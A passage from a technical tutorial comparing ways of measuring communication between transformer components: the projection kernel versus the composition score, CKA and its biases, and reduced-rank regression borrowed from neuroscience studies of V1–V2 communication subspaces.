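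An invertible change of coordinates inside a head doesn't change the span of its columns, so it doesn't affect the angles. Rotary position embeddings don't affect them either, because they rotate the head's 64 internal numbers. A pair of heads therefore has one set of angles for all distances between tokens, whereas the composition score C has a separate value for each distance.

The drawback is that the key side now involves only W_K. In the earlier example, a writer along the key column k₂ barely changed the attention scores, yet its direction lies inside the key subspace, so its angle to that subspace is 0°.

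### From a list of angles to one number

The projection kernel (PK) adds up the squared cosines, and it has two other forms that are easier to compute:

PK = Σ cos²θ_i = ‖UᵀU′‖² = tr(PP′)

Here the matrices P = UUᵀ and P′ = U′U′ᵀ project onto the two subspaces. The middle form follows because a matrix's squared Frobenius norm is the sum of its squared singular values. The last form follows from the cyclic property of the trace.

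PK is also a composition score. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so PP = P, and therefore ‖P′P‖² = tr(PP′) = PK. The squared norm of a projection matrix is the dimension of its subspace. If the dimensions are m and n, the composition score of the two projections satisfies

C² = PK / (mn)

and when the dimensions are equal, PK = (m·C)². In other words, PK is what the composition score measures if every direction of each component has the same gain.

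Subspace overlap divides PK by the smaller dimension. It runs from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 1, when the smaller one lies inside the larger. The two planes above have PK = 1.36 and an overlap of 0.68.

Other ways of condensing the angles can disagree widely. The table gives scores for two pairs of four-dimensional subspaces. One pair shares a single direction exactly and has no other overlap, while the other is moderately aligned in all four directions.

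| Measure | Angles 0°, 90°, 90°, 90° | Angles 60°, 60°, 60°, 60° |
|---|---|---|
| PK | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap (mean squared cosine) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Square root of overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean cosine | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Largest cosine | 1 | 0.5 |

PK and overlap cannot distinguish the two cases, but the mean cosine is higher for the diffuse alignment and the largest cosine is higher for the single shared direction.

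*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) uses the mean cosine to compare what attention writes with what later matrices read in small networks learning modular arithmetic. In this setting, good performance on new examples arrives long after the network has memorized the training set. The paper finds shared subspaces, but the alignment is not specific to networks that show this delay. The subspaces have 11 dimensions in a stream of 128. Two random subspaces of that size have a mean cosine of about 0.25, so a value of 0.3 would be unremarkable.

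Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, used only the largest cosine as their score. They trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to copy repeated sequences, and compared the ten strongest write directions of the first head with the ten strongest read directions of the second. The score jumped at around step 2,000, just as the model began to copy sequences unlike those in its training data. Using an average similarity instead gave analogous results. The largest cosine is a risky choice for bigger subspaces because two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream typically have a largest cosine above 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for ten-dimensional ones.

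Dividing by the smaller dimension also makes the overlap expected by chance depend on the larger one. Random subspaces have an average overlap equal to the larger dimension divided by d, which in GPT-2 small is 1/12 for two heads or for a neuron and a head, and 1/768 for two neurons. An overlap of 0.1 is therefore close to chance for two heads but about 77 times chance for two neurons, whereas C² has the same chance value in all three cases.

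Training can also produce very low overlap. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five hidden processes. When the processes were independent, the activations came to occupy about ten dimensions, with a separate orthogonal subspace for each process. Tracking every joint combination would have taken 242 dimensions. Two random planes within the ten dimensions would have an average overlap of 0.2, so the orthogonality suggests that training kept the processes apart. Judged against random planes in the model's full 120-dimensional residual stream, which would average only 1/60, the same near-zero overlap would look like chance. These are subspaces of activations, but low overlap between a writer and a reader that handle unrelated information could likewise be either learned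 or due to chance.

### How many directions to keep

Yamagiwa and colleagues keep all 64 dimensions of every head. They checked that every W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O in GPT-2 small has numerical rank 64, although a few singular values are close to zero. They also computed the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one. It equals 64 if all singular values are equal and approaches 1 if one dominates. The average was fairly close to 64, but some heads were noticeably lower, especially for W_O. For those heads, full-rank PK weights directions that the head barely uses as heavily as its main ones.

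Overlap is uninformative for large components if their subspaces keep full rank. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small reads from all 768 dimensions, and the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer together generally do too. Any subspace that a component writes to lies inside these read subspaces, so the overlap is always 1.

The alternative is to keep the top k singular directions, or enough of them to reach a chosen share of the squared gain (an energy cut-off). Both make the comparison depend on gain again, but as a threshold instead of a weight. The twelve-dimensional example from the last section shows how much this can matter. Its writer and reader each have two directions, one shared and one private.

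| Writer's gains (common, private) | Reader's gains (common, private) | C² | Overlap, k = 2 | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | undefined |
| 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the gains are equal, no single direction is strongest, so the subspace for k = 1 is not uniquely defined. Nearly equal gains in trained weights cause a milder version of this problem, because a tiny change in the weights can change which direction is selected.

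An energy cut-off is no more reliable. In the third row, the common direction carries 90% of the writer's squared gain and 20% of the reader's. A cut-off of 75% keeps only the common direction for the writer and only the private one for the reader, so the overlap is 0. At 85%, the reader keeps both directions, and their span contains the writer's one direction, so the overlap is 1. At 95%, both sides keep both directions and the overlap is 0.5. I would not trust a truncated overlap reported at a single cut-off unless something outside the weights determines that cut-off.

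Some papers justify their choice of rank. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* sets k = 11 because the network's solution relies on five main frequencies, which need two directions each, plus one more direction. Song and colleagues tested a choice of rank by intervention. They stacked the QK matrices of induction heads in GPT-2 and took the top 50 directions from which these matrices read. When they restricted the QK matrices of a quarter of all the model's heads to those 50 directions, the model's accuracy at copying fell only mildly. Removing the same directions instead reduced accuracy heavily. For this task, 50 directions pooled across several heads carry nearly all the information the heads need for matching. Full-rank PK counts more than that, 64 directions, for each head separately.

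When nothing determines the choice of k, it makes sense to compute the overlap for a range of k and divide each overlap by k/d, the value expected by chance. A high ratio that appears only at small k suggests a strong channel with few dimensions.

### The projection kernel against other measures

Yamagiwa and colleagues first tested a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. PK between the writer's output and the reader's keys was large for two pairs of heads and small for the rest. The two pairs linked the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. Only one of these pairs had stood out in the composition scores.

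In GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, with rank correlations of 0.885 for queries, 0.844 for keys and 0.866 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. Some of the drop is a selection effect, because a pair that scores low on one measure is included only if it scores high on the other. This lowers the correlation even if the measures differ only by noise. Still, anyone who looks only at the top-ranked pairs will see different pairs depending on the measure.

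PK's list matches the indirect-object circuit better than the composition score's list does. PK's top 20 pairs for queries include the link from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to the name mover 9.6, and its top 20 for keys include links from the previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. Over the three routes, 18 of PK's 60 top pairs join two heads with known roles, compared with 3 for the composition score.

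Yamagiwa and colleagues also ranked all the pairs by each measure and checked how early heads with known roles appeared. They summarized this as PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of heads found so far that have a known role) against recall (the share of all heads with known roles found so far). They repeated the test on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which have about half a billion parameters each. A ranking unrelated to the heads' roles would score roughly the share of all heads that have a known role, which is given in the last row.

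| Measure | GPT-2 small: queries | Keys | Values | Average | BLOOM-560M: average | Qwen2-0.5B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PK | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Composition score of W_O with W_Q, W_K or W_V alone | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA on weights | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
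| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |
| Share of heads with a label | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

PK has the best average in all three models, and the composition score in GPT-2 small is barely above the base rate. The score in the third row keeps the gains but leaves out the matrices on the side of each head away from the shared stream, which are the writer's W_V and the reader's other attention matrix. Leaving them out closes between a quarter and two thirds of the gap between the composition score and PK. This suggests that the gains of the matrices that touch the shared stream only partly explain why the composition score does worse.

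PK does worst on values. In GPT-2 small it scores 0.289, not far above 0.25, and in the other two models some other measure scores higher. Its top 20 pairs for values include only one pair of labeled heads and omit the known value links into the S-inhibition heads. Such links can be only one or two directions wide, and a single shared direction raises PK from its chance value of 5.3 to only about 6.2.

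### What the labels can and cannot test

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity score highest in the values column, yet neither, as applied here, can detect whether a reader takes input from the directions a writer writes to. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a measure detects communication.

CKA usually compares two sets of activations on the same examples. When it is applied to two heads' weight matrices W and W′, its numerator is the inner product of WᵀW and W′ᵀW′, after centering. Each is a 64 × 64 table of dot products among one head's columns. Rotating the writer's output until it was perpendicular to everything the reader reads would change neither the writer's table nor the score. Procrustes similarity would not change either, because it first rotates one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible.

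These measures must therefore reflect something else that correlates with having a label, and layer is a likely candidate. In GPT-2 small, 13 of the 36 heads in layers 9–11 have labels from the indirect-object task, compared with 2 of the 24 heads in layers 0 and 1. The top pairs under CKA and Procrustes similarity cluster in late layers, while many early heads rank near the top under the composition score. CKA's top pairs even include more that join two labeled heads than PK's do, 22 compared with 18.

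This weakens the GPT-2 result, where PK's average is only 0.039 higher than that of a measure that cannot detect communication. The evidence for PK is stronger in the other two models, where it scores about twice the base rate. CKA scores slightly above the base rate in BLOOM-560M and below it in Qwen2-0.5B.

The labels also apply to heads rather than connections, so two labeled heads that never interact count as a success, and an unlabeled pair with a real connection counts as a failure. Some labels come from outside the circuit analysis, because Yamagiwa and colleagues added heads that ranked in the top ten for previous-token or induction attention. Their list also omits two of the circuit's four original induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9. They acknowledge that the measures need testing on other known circuits. A more direct test would record where connections confirmed by intervention fall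 in the ranking.

Another test compared queries with queries, keys with keys and so on, to see whether heads with the same role have similar subspaces. In GPT-2 small, the average PR-AUC was 0.047 for PK, 0.013 for the composition score and 0.038 for Procrustes similarity. The values are low because matching pairs are rare. Only 15 of 10,296 pairs join two induction heads. PK did best on the keys of induction heads, where it scored 0.685 and the composition score got 0.066. The composition score did better than PK on previous-token heads. These results are evidence that heads share geometry, but not that they communicate.

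In Qwen2-0.5B, part of PK's advantage on this second test is an artifact of shared key weights. Each layer has 14 query heads but only two sets of key and value weights, so heads that share a set have identical key subspaces. PK, CKA and Procrustes similarity all give identical matrices their top score, and they get almost the same result on keys, between 0.046 and 0.048. The composition score has no fixed top score for identical matrices, and it gets 0.005.

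Another advantage of PK is that it depends less on how the weights are prepared. In GPT-2 small, 57 of PK's 60 top pairs stayed in the top 60 after LayerNorm was folded into the weights and the writers were centered, but only 16 of the composition score's did. Sensitivity alone isn't a reason to reject the composition score, but preparing the weights didn't improve its agreement with the labels. After preparation, none of its 60 top pairs joined two labeled heads, compared with 17 of PK's. Software can also change the preparation without the user noticing. Until version 3 in April 2026, TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, prepared weights this way by default when loading a model. Current versions don't, so the same code can now produce quite different composition scores.

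### The hub head 4.7

Head 4.7 kept appearing in PK's top pairs, although it has no role in the indirect-object circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how central each head is with two scores. For the inlet score, they found the later head whose reading subspace best matched each earlier head's output, and credited the later head with the PK of that match. For the outlet score, they found the earlier head that best matched each later reader, and credited the earlier head. Head 4.7 had the highest inlet score for values, 228, and the highest outlet score for keys, 264. It also ranked third as an outlet for queries and for values. The previous-token head 4.11 ranked second as an outlet for keys, which is consistent with Wang's survey, where it was the strongest writer into induction heads.

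Yamagiwa and colleagues identify head 4.7 as an identity head, in which each token attends mainly to itself. Such a head could collect what many earlier heads wrote at a token and rewrite it in directions that later heads read. Heads 5.2 and 6.3 in BLOOM-560M have a similar profile.

The label fits head 4.7 loosely. On the random repeated sequences used to score heads, 4.7 put an average of only 36% of its attention on its own position, compared with 97% for head 0.3. The residual stream also carries every earlier output forward, so later heads may not need a relay. The researchers note that separating 4.7's contribution from what the stream already carries needs further analysis. A high hub score could also come from directions that nearly every component uses. The inlet and outlet scores don't correct for layer either, and a head in layer 1 has only 12 possible writers.

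### When to weight by gain

Wang objects that PK discards the channel gains, while Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the composition score depends too heavily on them. In most of the highest-scoring pairs that Yamagiwa and colleagues examined, between 10 and 100 of the 4,096 products of directions make up most of C². Both descriptions are accurate, and which property counts as a fault depends on the question being asked.

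If two heads in GPT-2 small have the same strongest direction, which carries 30% of each head's squared gain, and everything else is aligned at chance, C² is about 70 times its chance value but PK is only 16% above its own. If the heads instead share eight directions exactly, each carrying 0.1% of the squared gain in both heads, PK is more than twice its chance value and C² is indistinguishable from chance.

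The measure should include gain if you want to know which writers affect a reader most, or which pairs to test first by ablation. Gain is also needed for components that span the whole stream, such as the unembedding. Leaving it out makes more sense if you want to know whether a broad route exists, even a weak one, or if the weights come from models prepared in different ways. For two neurons, PK and C² are equal, so the choice makes no difference. For heads, computing both measures takes little compute. A high C² with an ordinary PK suggests a narrow, strong channel, while a high PK with an ordinary C² suggests a wide, weak one.

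Neither measure accounts for how large the model's activations are along each direction. One remedy is to replace the writer's OV matrix W with WΣ^½, where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the inputs z that W receives on some text. ‖RW‖² then equals the average squared length of the signal after the reader's matrix R is applied.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a data-weighted similarity to compare heads' reading subspaces with each other and their writing subspaces with each other. The reading subspaces were about as similar as random data-weighted matrices, or slightly less similar, and the writing subspaces were slightly less distinct. The paper describes these effects as very weak. The comparison concerns how heads divide up the residual stream and doesn't show which heads receive each other's output.

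## Measuring from activations with CKA and regression

The composition score and the projection kernel show which connections a model's weights permit. To find out which of those connections carry signals on real text, you have to run the model and compare the components' activations. Researchers mostly do this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar two sets of activations are, or with regression, which predicts one set from the other. CKA is widely used to compare networks, but it is a poor measure of communication. Regression is better, though on its own it can't distinguish a signal that one component sent to the other from a signal that both received from elsewhere.

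### Linear CKA step by step

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for finding which layers correspond in networks trained from different random starting points. Let X be a table of one component's activations, with a row for each of n examples and a column for each coordinate. Y holds another component's activations on the same examples, and may have a different number of columns. In a transformer, an example is usually one token position. The calculation has four steps:

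1. Subtract from each column of X and Y its mean.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is an n × n table of dot products between examples.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large if examples that resemble each other in X also resemble each other in Y.
4. Divide by the Frobenius norms of K and L.

The sum in step 3 equals ‖YᵀX‖², which gives a shorter formula:

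CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The matrices in this version don't grow with the number of examples, so a program can build them up batch by batch. The score is 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y, and 1 if Y is a rotated and rescaled copy of X.

CKA therefore measures only how similarly the two sets of activations arrange the same examples. It depends on the relative sizes of the distances between examples, not just their order. If the distances in Y were the square roots of those in X, every example would keep the same nearest neighbors, yet CKA would generally be below 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can agree on the order of all distances and still fail a test based on CKA for this reason alone.

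CKA stays the same if you rotate Y, multiply it by a constant, or add the same vector to every row, but it changes if you stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity to stretching. They proved that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as examples. Such a measure also doesn't account for which directions have the most variance, and they found that those directions tend to be similar across separately trained networks.

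Rotating either set of activations alone leaves the CKA score the same. This invariance is useful for comparing two networks that have no coordinates in common. But two components of one transformer share coordinates, and because CKA ignores rotations, it can't measure whether the reader uses the writer's directions.

### Why similar activations need not mean transmission

Let a, b and c be uncorrelated signals with variance 1. A sender's activations are X = (10a, b), so most of its variance is in a. A receiver has activations Y = (10a, c), so it receives a but not b. After division by the number of samples, YᵀX has a single nonzero entry, 100, which is the variance of 10a. XᵀX and YᵀY each have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has Frobenius norm √10,001. CKA is therefore 100²/10,001, or about 0.9999, even though b is missing from the receiver.

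The second receiver has Y = (10c, b). It receives b intact, but the only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 1, so CKA is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. If b is the signal that matters, for example a flag for a repeated name, CKA ranks the two receivers in the wrong order.

Writing CKA in terms of principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, shows why this happens. Let X's components have variances λ_k, let Y's have variances μ_l, and let r_kl be the correlation between component k of X and component l of Y. Then

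CKA = Σ λ_k μ_l r_kl² / (√Σλ_k² √Σμ_l²)

The formula resembles that of the composition score, but it uses variances instead of gains and correlations across examples instead of angles in the stream. Here, a correlation between two large components counts 10,000 times as much as one between two small ones.

The first receiver's high score also doesn't show that the sender supplied a. Two heads in the same layer can have a CKA of exactly 1 even though neither can send the other anything. This happens if they attend to the same positions and copy the same 64 directions of the stream with equal gain, each into its own set of output directions, because one head's output is then a rotation of the other's. To a lesser degree, heads in different layers can also have similar outputs without communicating, since both may depend on the token at the current position, which each can read from the embedding.

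Comparing the whole stream at two layers is worse, because the stream carries earlier content forward unchanged. Suppose the stream has equal variance in every direction, and each layer adds an uncorrelated output with a tenth of that variance. CKA with the original stream is then 1/1.1, or about 0.91, after one layer and 1/1.5, or about 0.67, after five, even if none of the layers read anything from the original stream. Any test of communication should therefore compare one component's output with another's input.

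A high score doesn't guarantee similar behavior either. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that representations that seem similar can produce different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations.

### Large directions and outlying examples

Ding and colleagues found in 2021 that CKA neglects small directions in real networks. It barely changes when a representation's low-variance principal components are removed, even when a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) becomes much less accurate without them. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) explains this sensitivity to large directions mathematically and shows that CKA can be similarly sensitive to a single example.

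Take a set of activations and a copy in which one example has moved far away. As the distance grows, CKA between the two tends to

(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x̂‖² / average of ‖x‖²) · √D

where x̂ is the original position of the moved example. D is the participation ratio, (Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k², which counts the dimensions that carry substantial variance. With 10,000 examples, a moved example of typical length and D = 100, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 of the 10,000 rows are identical.

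If the activations have equal variance in 100 dimensions, moving one of the 10,000 examples out to about 40 times the typical length is enough to halve CKA. The same outlier can also inflate CKA, giving two otherwise unrelated sets a value of about 0.67 if both contain it at the same row. Nguyen and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2022, tracing the high CKA between later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. Language models are also prone to this problem because they have a few rogue dimensions with very large activations.

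Davari and colleagues showed that CKA can drop sharply even when the next layer receives exactly the same signal, because the shift that lowers CKA can be perpendicular to all of that layer's weights. This is the most damaging part of their analysis for using CKA to measure communication. They also optimized networks to have a chosen high or low CKA without much change in what the networks did.

Recording activations after layer normalization, as the reading component receives them, partly avoids this problem by limiting the norm of each example's activation vector. You can also recompute the score without the few examples with the largest norms and without the largest principal component. If the score changes a lot, it mostly reflected those examples or that component.

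### Bias when examples are few

Unrelated activations should score 0, but chance correlations always push the score up because the formula above is a ratio of squared norms and can't be negative. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the score approaches 1 for random, unrelated matrices as the ratio of features to examples grows. For independent Gaussian activations with equal variance in all p dimensions, the expected score over n examples is roughly p/(n + p).

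| Examples | CKA of unrelated activations, 64 dimensions | CKA of unrelated activations, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 0.008 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the participation ratio replaces p, and the bias is smaller than you would expect from the number of columns. But neighboring tokens are not independent, so 10,000 tokens from twenty documents may amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent examples. In a comparison of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found linear CKA stable with 10,000 images. A nonlinear version that emphasizes each example's close neighbors still varied slightly more, even with 30,000.

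Much of the bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, where each example is paired with itself. These entries are large regardless of what the two components have in common. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a version of CKA that sets the diagonals to zero and works on small batches. With this kind of correction, scores can range from −1 to 1, and those for unrelated activations scatter around 0.

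The correction can't be complete, however. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. CKA is a ratio, and dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't generally give an unbiased result. They recommend studying a related quantity that avoids the division. Let S(X, Y) be ‖YᵀX‖²/n², divided by the number of columns of X and by the number of columns of Y. The squared centered kernel distance (CKD) is

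CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y)

Each term has an unbiased estimator, so CKD² has one too. Xiong and colleagues showed that its variance is at most a constant times (CKD²·ε + ε²), where ε is 1/n plus one over the number of neurons sampled on each side. This rate does not get worse when the inputs are as complex as natural images. Neuroscientists need the neuron terms because they record only a small sample of a brain area. In a transformer you can record every coordinate of a component, so only the number of examples limits the estimate.

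CKD doesn't measure communication, despite its better statistical properties. In the two-variable example, CKD² is 0.5 for the receiver that lost b and 5,000 for the one that received b. Doubling all of one component's activations also changes CKD but not CKA.

### Predicting the receiver from the sender

Regression measures how well a linear function of the sender's activations predicts the receiver's. Unlike CKA, its result depends on which component is the predictor. If the sender is still X = (10a, b) and the receiver is Y = b, then X explains all of Y's variance, while Y explains 1/101 of X's, or about 1%. CKA is 0.01 in both directions. Kornblith and colleagues note that the share of variance regression explains doesn't change when the predictor is transformed by an invertible linear map. A signal's low variance in the sender therefore doesn't lower the score if the receiver depends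 on that signal.

Ordinary regression returns a full matrix of weights, which is hard to interpret and easy to overfit. Reduced-rank regression adds the condition that only r independent patterns may pass:

Y = XB + E, where B has rank at most r

Here E is whatever the prediction misses, and the method chooses B to make ‖Y − XB‖² as small as possible. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, give the solution in three steps:

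1. Compute the ordinary least-squares weights, B_LS = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.
2. Find the r largest principal components of the predictions XB_LS, and put them in the columns of a matrix V_r.
3. Project the weights onto those components: B = B_LS V_r V_rᵀ.

The columns of B_LS V_r are the input axes, the patterns of sender activity that affect the prediction. Neuroscientists call the span of these axes the communication subspace. Sender activity perpendicular to it is private, meaning it doesn't change the predicted receiver activity. The columns of V_r are the output axes, the patterns of receiver activity that the regression can predict from the sender.

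Taking the SVD of B_LS and keeping its r largest gains can select the wrong route, because it ignores how much the input varies. Suppose one route has a gain of 2 and an input variance of 1, while another has a gain of 1 and an input variance of 9. With r = 1, the SVD keeps the first route, as does a measure based on weights alone. The signal that arrives has variance 2² × 1 = 4 on the first route and 1² × 9 = 9 on the second, so reduced-rank regression keeps the second.

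A closely related method, principal component regression, predicts Y from only the largest principal components of X, which assumes that the sender transmits its largest patterns. Another, canonical correlation analysis, finds the pair of patterns, one in X and one in Y, with the highest correlation, however little variance they have. The table shows the results of all these methods for the two receivers from before.

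| Measure | Y = (10a, c): b is lost | Y = (10c, b): b arrives |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Share of Y's variance predicted from X | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| The same, from X's largest principal component only | 0.990 | 0 |
| Canonical correlations | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Input axis from reduced-rank regression, r = 1 | a | b |
| Share of variance predicted along the output axis | 1 | 1 |
| Input alignment index | 1 | 0 |

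The overall share of predicted variance is almost as misleading as CKA, because it weights the receiver's directions by their variance. But regression also returns the axes. For the second receiver, it shows that one direction of the sender perfectly predicts one direction of the receiver, and that this direction is b. Canonical correlation analysis finds the same pair of directions, but its summary scores don't distinguish the two cases.

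The last row is an index that Wu and Pillow introduced. It measures where the variance that passes through B falls between the minimum and maximum possible if B were rotated relative to the sender's principal components. A value near 0 means that the channel uses the sender's lowest-variance patterns, which CKA would miss.

With limited data, adding a ridge penalty helps by discouraging large weights. The only change is that XᵀX becomes XᵀX + λI in step 1. But the penalty brings back some of CKA's bias toward high-variance directions. In the two-variable example, with 1,000 examples and λ = 5,000, it shrinks the weight on 10a by 5% and the weight on b by 83%. Rescaling the sender's directions to equal variance beforehand removes this bias but amplifies directions that contain only noise.

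### The communication subspace between V1 and V2

Semedo and colleagues brought this method to neuroscience in 2019, recording many neurons at once in V1 and V2, two densely connected areas of the primate visual system. The Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) describes how they used one group of V1 neurons to predict both the V2 neurons and a second group of V1 neurons, which served as the control. If V2 simply followed the activity V1 neurons share, the same patterns in the first group should predict both targets.

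The animals watched drifting gratings. Semedo and colleagues counted spikes in 100-millisecond bins and subtracted each neuron's average response at each moment after the stimulus appeared. This left only the fluctuations from one trial to the next, so the two areas couldn't correlate just because both responded to the grating. They fitted a separate regression for each grating and chose its rank by ten-fold cross-validation, taking the smallest rank whose accuracy was within one standard error of the best.

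Semedo's thesis, *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018), reports that V2's fluctuations followed a small subset of V1's activity patterns, and that these were not the largest patterns shared among V1 neurons. A method limited to V1's largest shared patterns would have missed much of what reached V2.

Wu and Pillow reanalyzed one session, with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons. Predictions of held-out data were best at rank 4, out of a possible 37. With a ridge penalty of 5,000, the predictions improved at every rank and peaked at rank 7. Noise had evidently hidden some of the extra dimensions, so the estimated rank depends as much on the data and the fitting as on the brain. Fitting each stimulus separately can also make communication appear to use fewer dimensions than it does. If each of eight gratings used two dimensions of its own, each fit would find only two, although the areas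 shared sixteen.

Simpler statistics can't replace the axes in the result. Thivierge and Pilzak (2022), in *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, simulated a sender and a receiver and varied the share of the sender's patterns that the connections blocked, from 1% to 100%. That share had no detectable relation to average firing rates, average connection strength, or the average correlation between pairs of neurons.

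Thivierge and Pilzak also fitted real recordings from V1 and V2, and report that V1 explained 96% of V2's variance. They appear to have fitted and scored the same smoothed trials, so much of that figure may be due to overfitting. For a transformer, testing on whole documents left out of the fit, rather than scattered tokens, guards against this, because tokens from the same document resemble each other.

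### How the receiver can hide real communication

A poor prediction doesn't show that two areas fail to communicate. Gozel and Doiron (2024), in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, built a network of spiking model neurons whose layers were known to communicate. A sender layer drove a receiver layer through excitatory connections, with no connections back. They sampled 50 neurons from each layer and applied reduced-rank regression.

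They then disrupted the balance between excitation and inhibition in one layer at a time, by making inhibition either reach further or act more slowly. Disrupting the balance in the receiver made its activity harder to predict and lowered the estimated rank, while disrupting it in the sender had the opposite effects. The connections between the layers stayed the same, so the changes in the score came entirely from activity within the layers.

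Wider inhibition disturbed the receiver differently from slow inhibition, by making its responses nonlinear. Gozel and Doiron tested this by presenting two uneven inputs separately, adding up the responses, and comparing the sum with the response to both inputs at once. The sum differed from the combined response by 5.3 spikes per second in the average neuron, compared with 1.1 under slow inhibition. Under wider inhibition, the sender still drove the receiver, but a linear fit couldn't detect this.

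Slow inhibition left the mapping roughly linear but made the receiver chaotic. Gozel and Doiron replayed the same sender activity twice, changing only the receiver's starting voltages, and the receiver's overall activity differed between the two runs. This variation can't be predicted from the sender's activity.

Regression can also miss a connection that a third variable switches on and off. In *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, Celotto, Sooter and colleagues (2026) simulated a source signal that reached its target only in proportion to a gating variable that averaged zero. Ordinary reduced-rank regression on the source signal explained none of the target's variance, however strong the gated connection was. They recovered the connection by adding terms that multiply the source by the gating variable.

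### Interaction without direction

The opposite error is to find a communication subspace when nothing passes from sender to receiver. Celotto and colleagues argue that regression on activity recorded at the same moment captures how two populations vary together, not directed transmission. Swapping the two populations and comparing the fits doesn't settle the direction either. They prefer the term "additive interaction subspace" to "communication subspace." Wu and Pillow also call the usual term misleading, because the same result could come from a third area that drives both populations, or from signals traveling from the supposed receiver to the supposed sender.

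If the third variable is known, its effect can be partly corrected for. Celotto and colleagues first predict both the source and the target from it, subtract the predictions, and run the regression on what is left. In their simulations, skipping this step inflated the estimated rank whenever the third variable drove both the source and the target. When they chose the rank by held-out accuracy alone, they falsely detected an interaction in 18% of simulations that had none. Adding a significance test reduced this to 4%.

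Neither correction helps with a common cause that nobody recorded. In the brain, researchers can intervene instead. Javadzadeh (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced one of two visual areas in mice while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, and which neurons were affected changed within a tenth of a second. A shared input alone cannot produce such an effect.

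### What carries over to a transformer

The direction of influence is mostly clear in a transformer. In a single pass over a fixed text, information goes from earlier to later layers and positions, so a head in layer 9 cannot affect a head in layer 3. The exception is text generation, where each new token becomes part of the next input, so a late layer can influence an early layer at the next position. Measuring on fixed text avoids this.

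A forward pass has no chaotic activity of its own, but the rest of the residual stream affects the fit in much the same way, because the reader also receives what hundreds of other components have written. Nonlinearity is also a problem here. A linear fit can miss a strong dependence that passes through an activation function or the softmax, so it is better to predict a head's queries, keys and values than its output.

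The choice of positions to compare also matters. In the induction circuit, the induction head reads the previous-token head's signal through its key at B but produces its output at the later A. A regression that pairs the two heads' outputs position by position would miss this connection, which would show up if the previous-token head's output were paired with the induction head's keys.

Attention also acts as a gate like the one Celotto and colleagues simulated. Suppose a reader receives the writer's full signal at 2% of positions and none of it at the rest. A regression of the reader's output on that signal explains only 2% of the variance, even though the signal passes perfectly when the gate is open. Predicting the reader's value vectors from the signal, before attention weights them, measures the channel separately from the gate. The attention pattern then shows when the channel is in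 use.

Common causes remain the main difficulty, but in a transformer you can write down exactly how much they contribute. Let each row of X hold the 64 numbers that a writing head feeds into W_O at one position. (The head's output in the full stream would not work as a predictor, because it fills only 64 of the 768 dimensions and XᵀX would have no inverse.) Let S hold everything else in the stream at the same positions, with layer normalization's division already applied to both. The reader's keys are then

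Y = X W_Oᵀ W_K + S W_K

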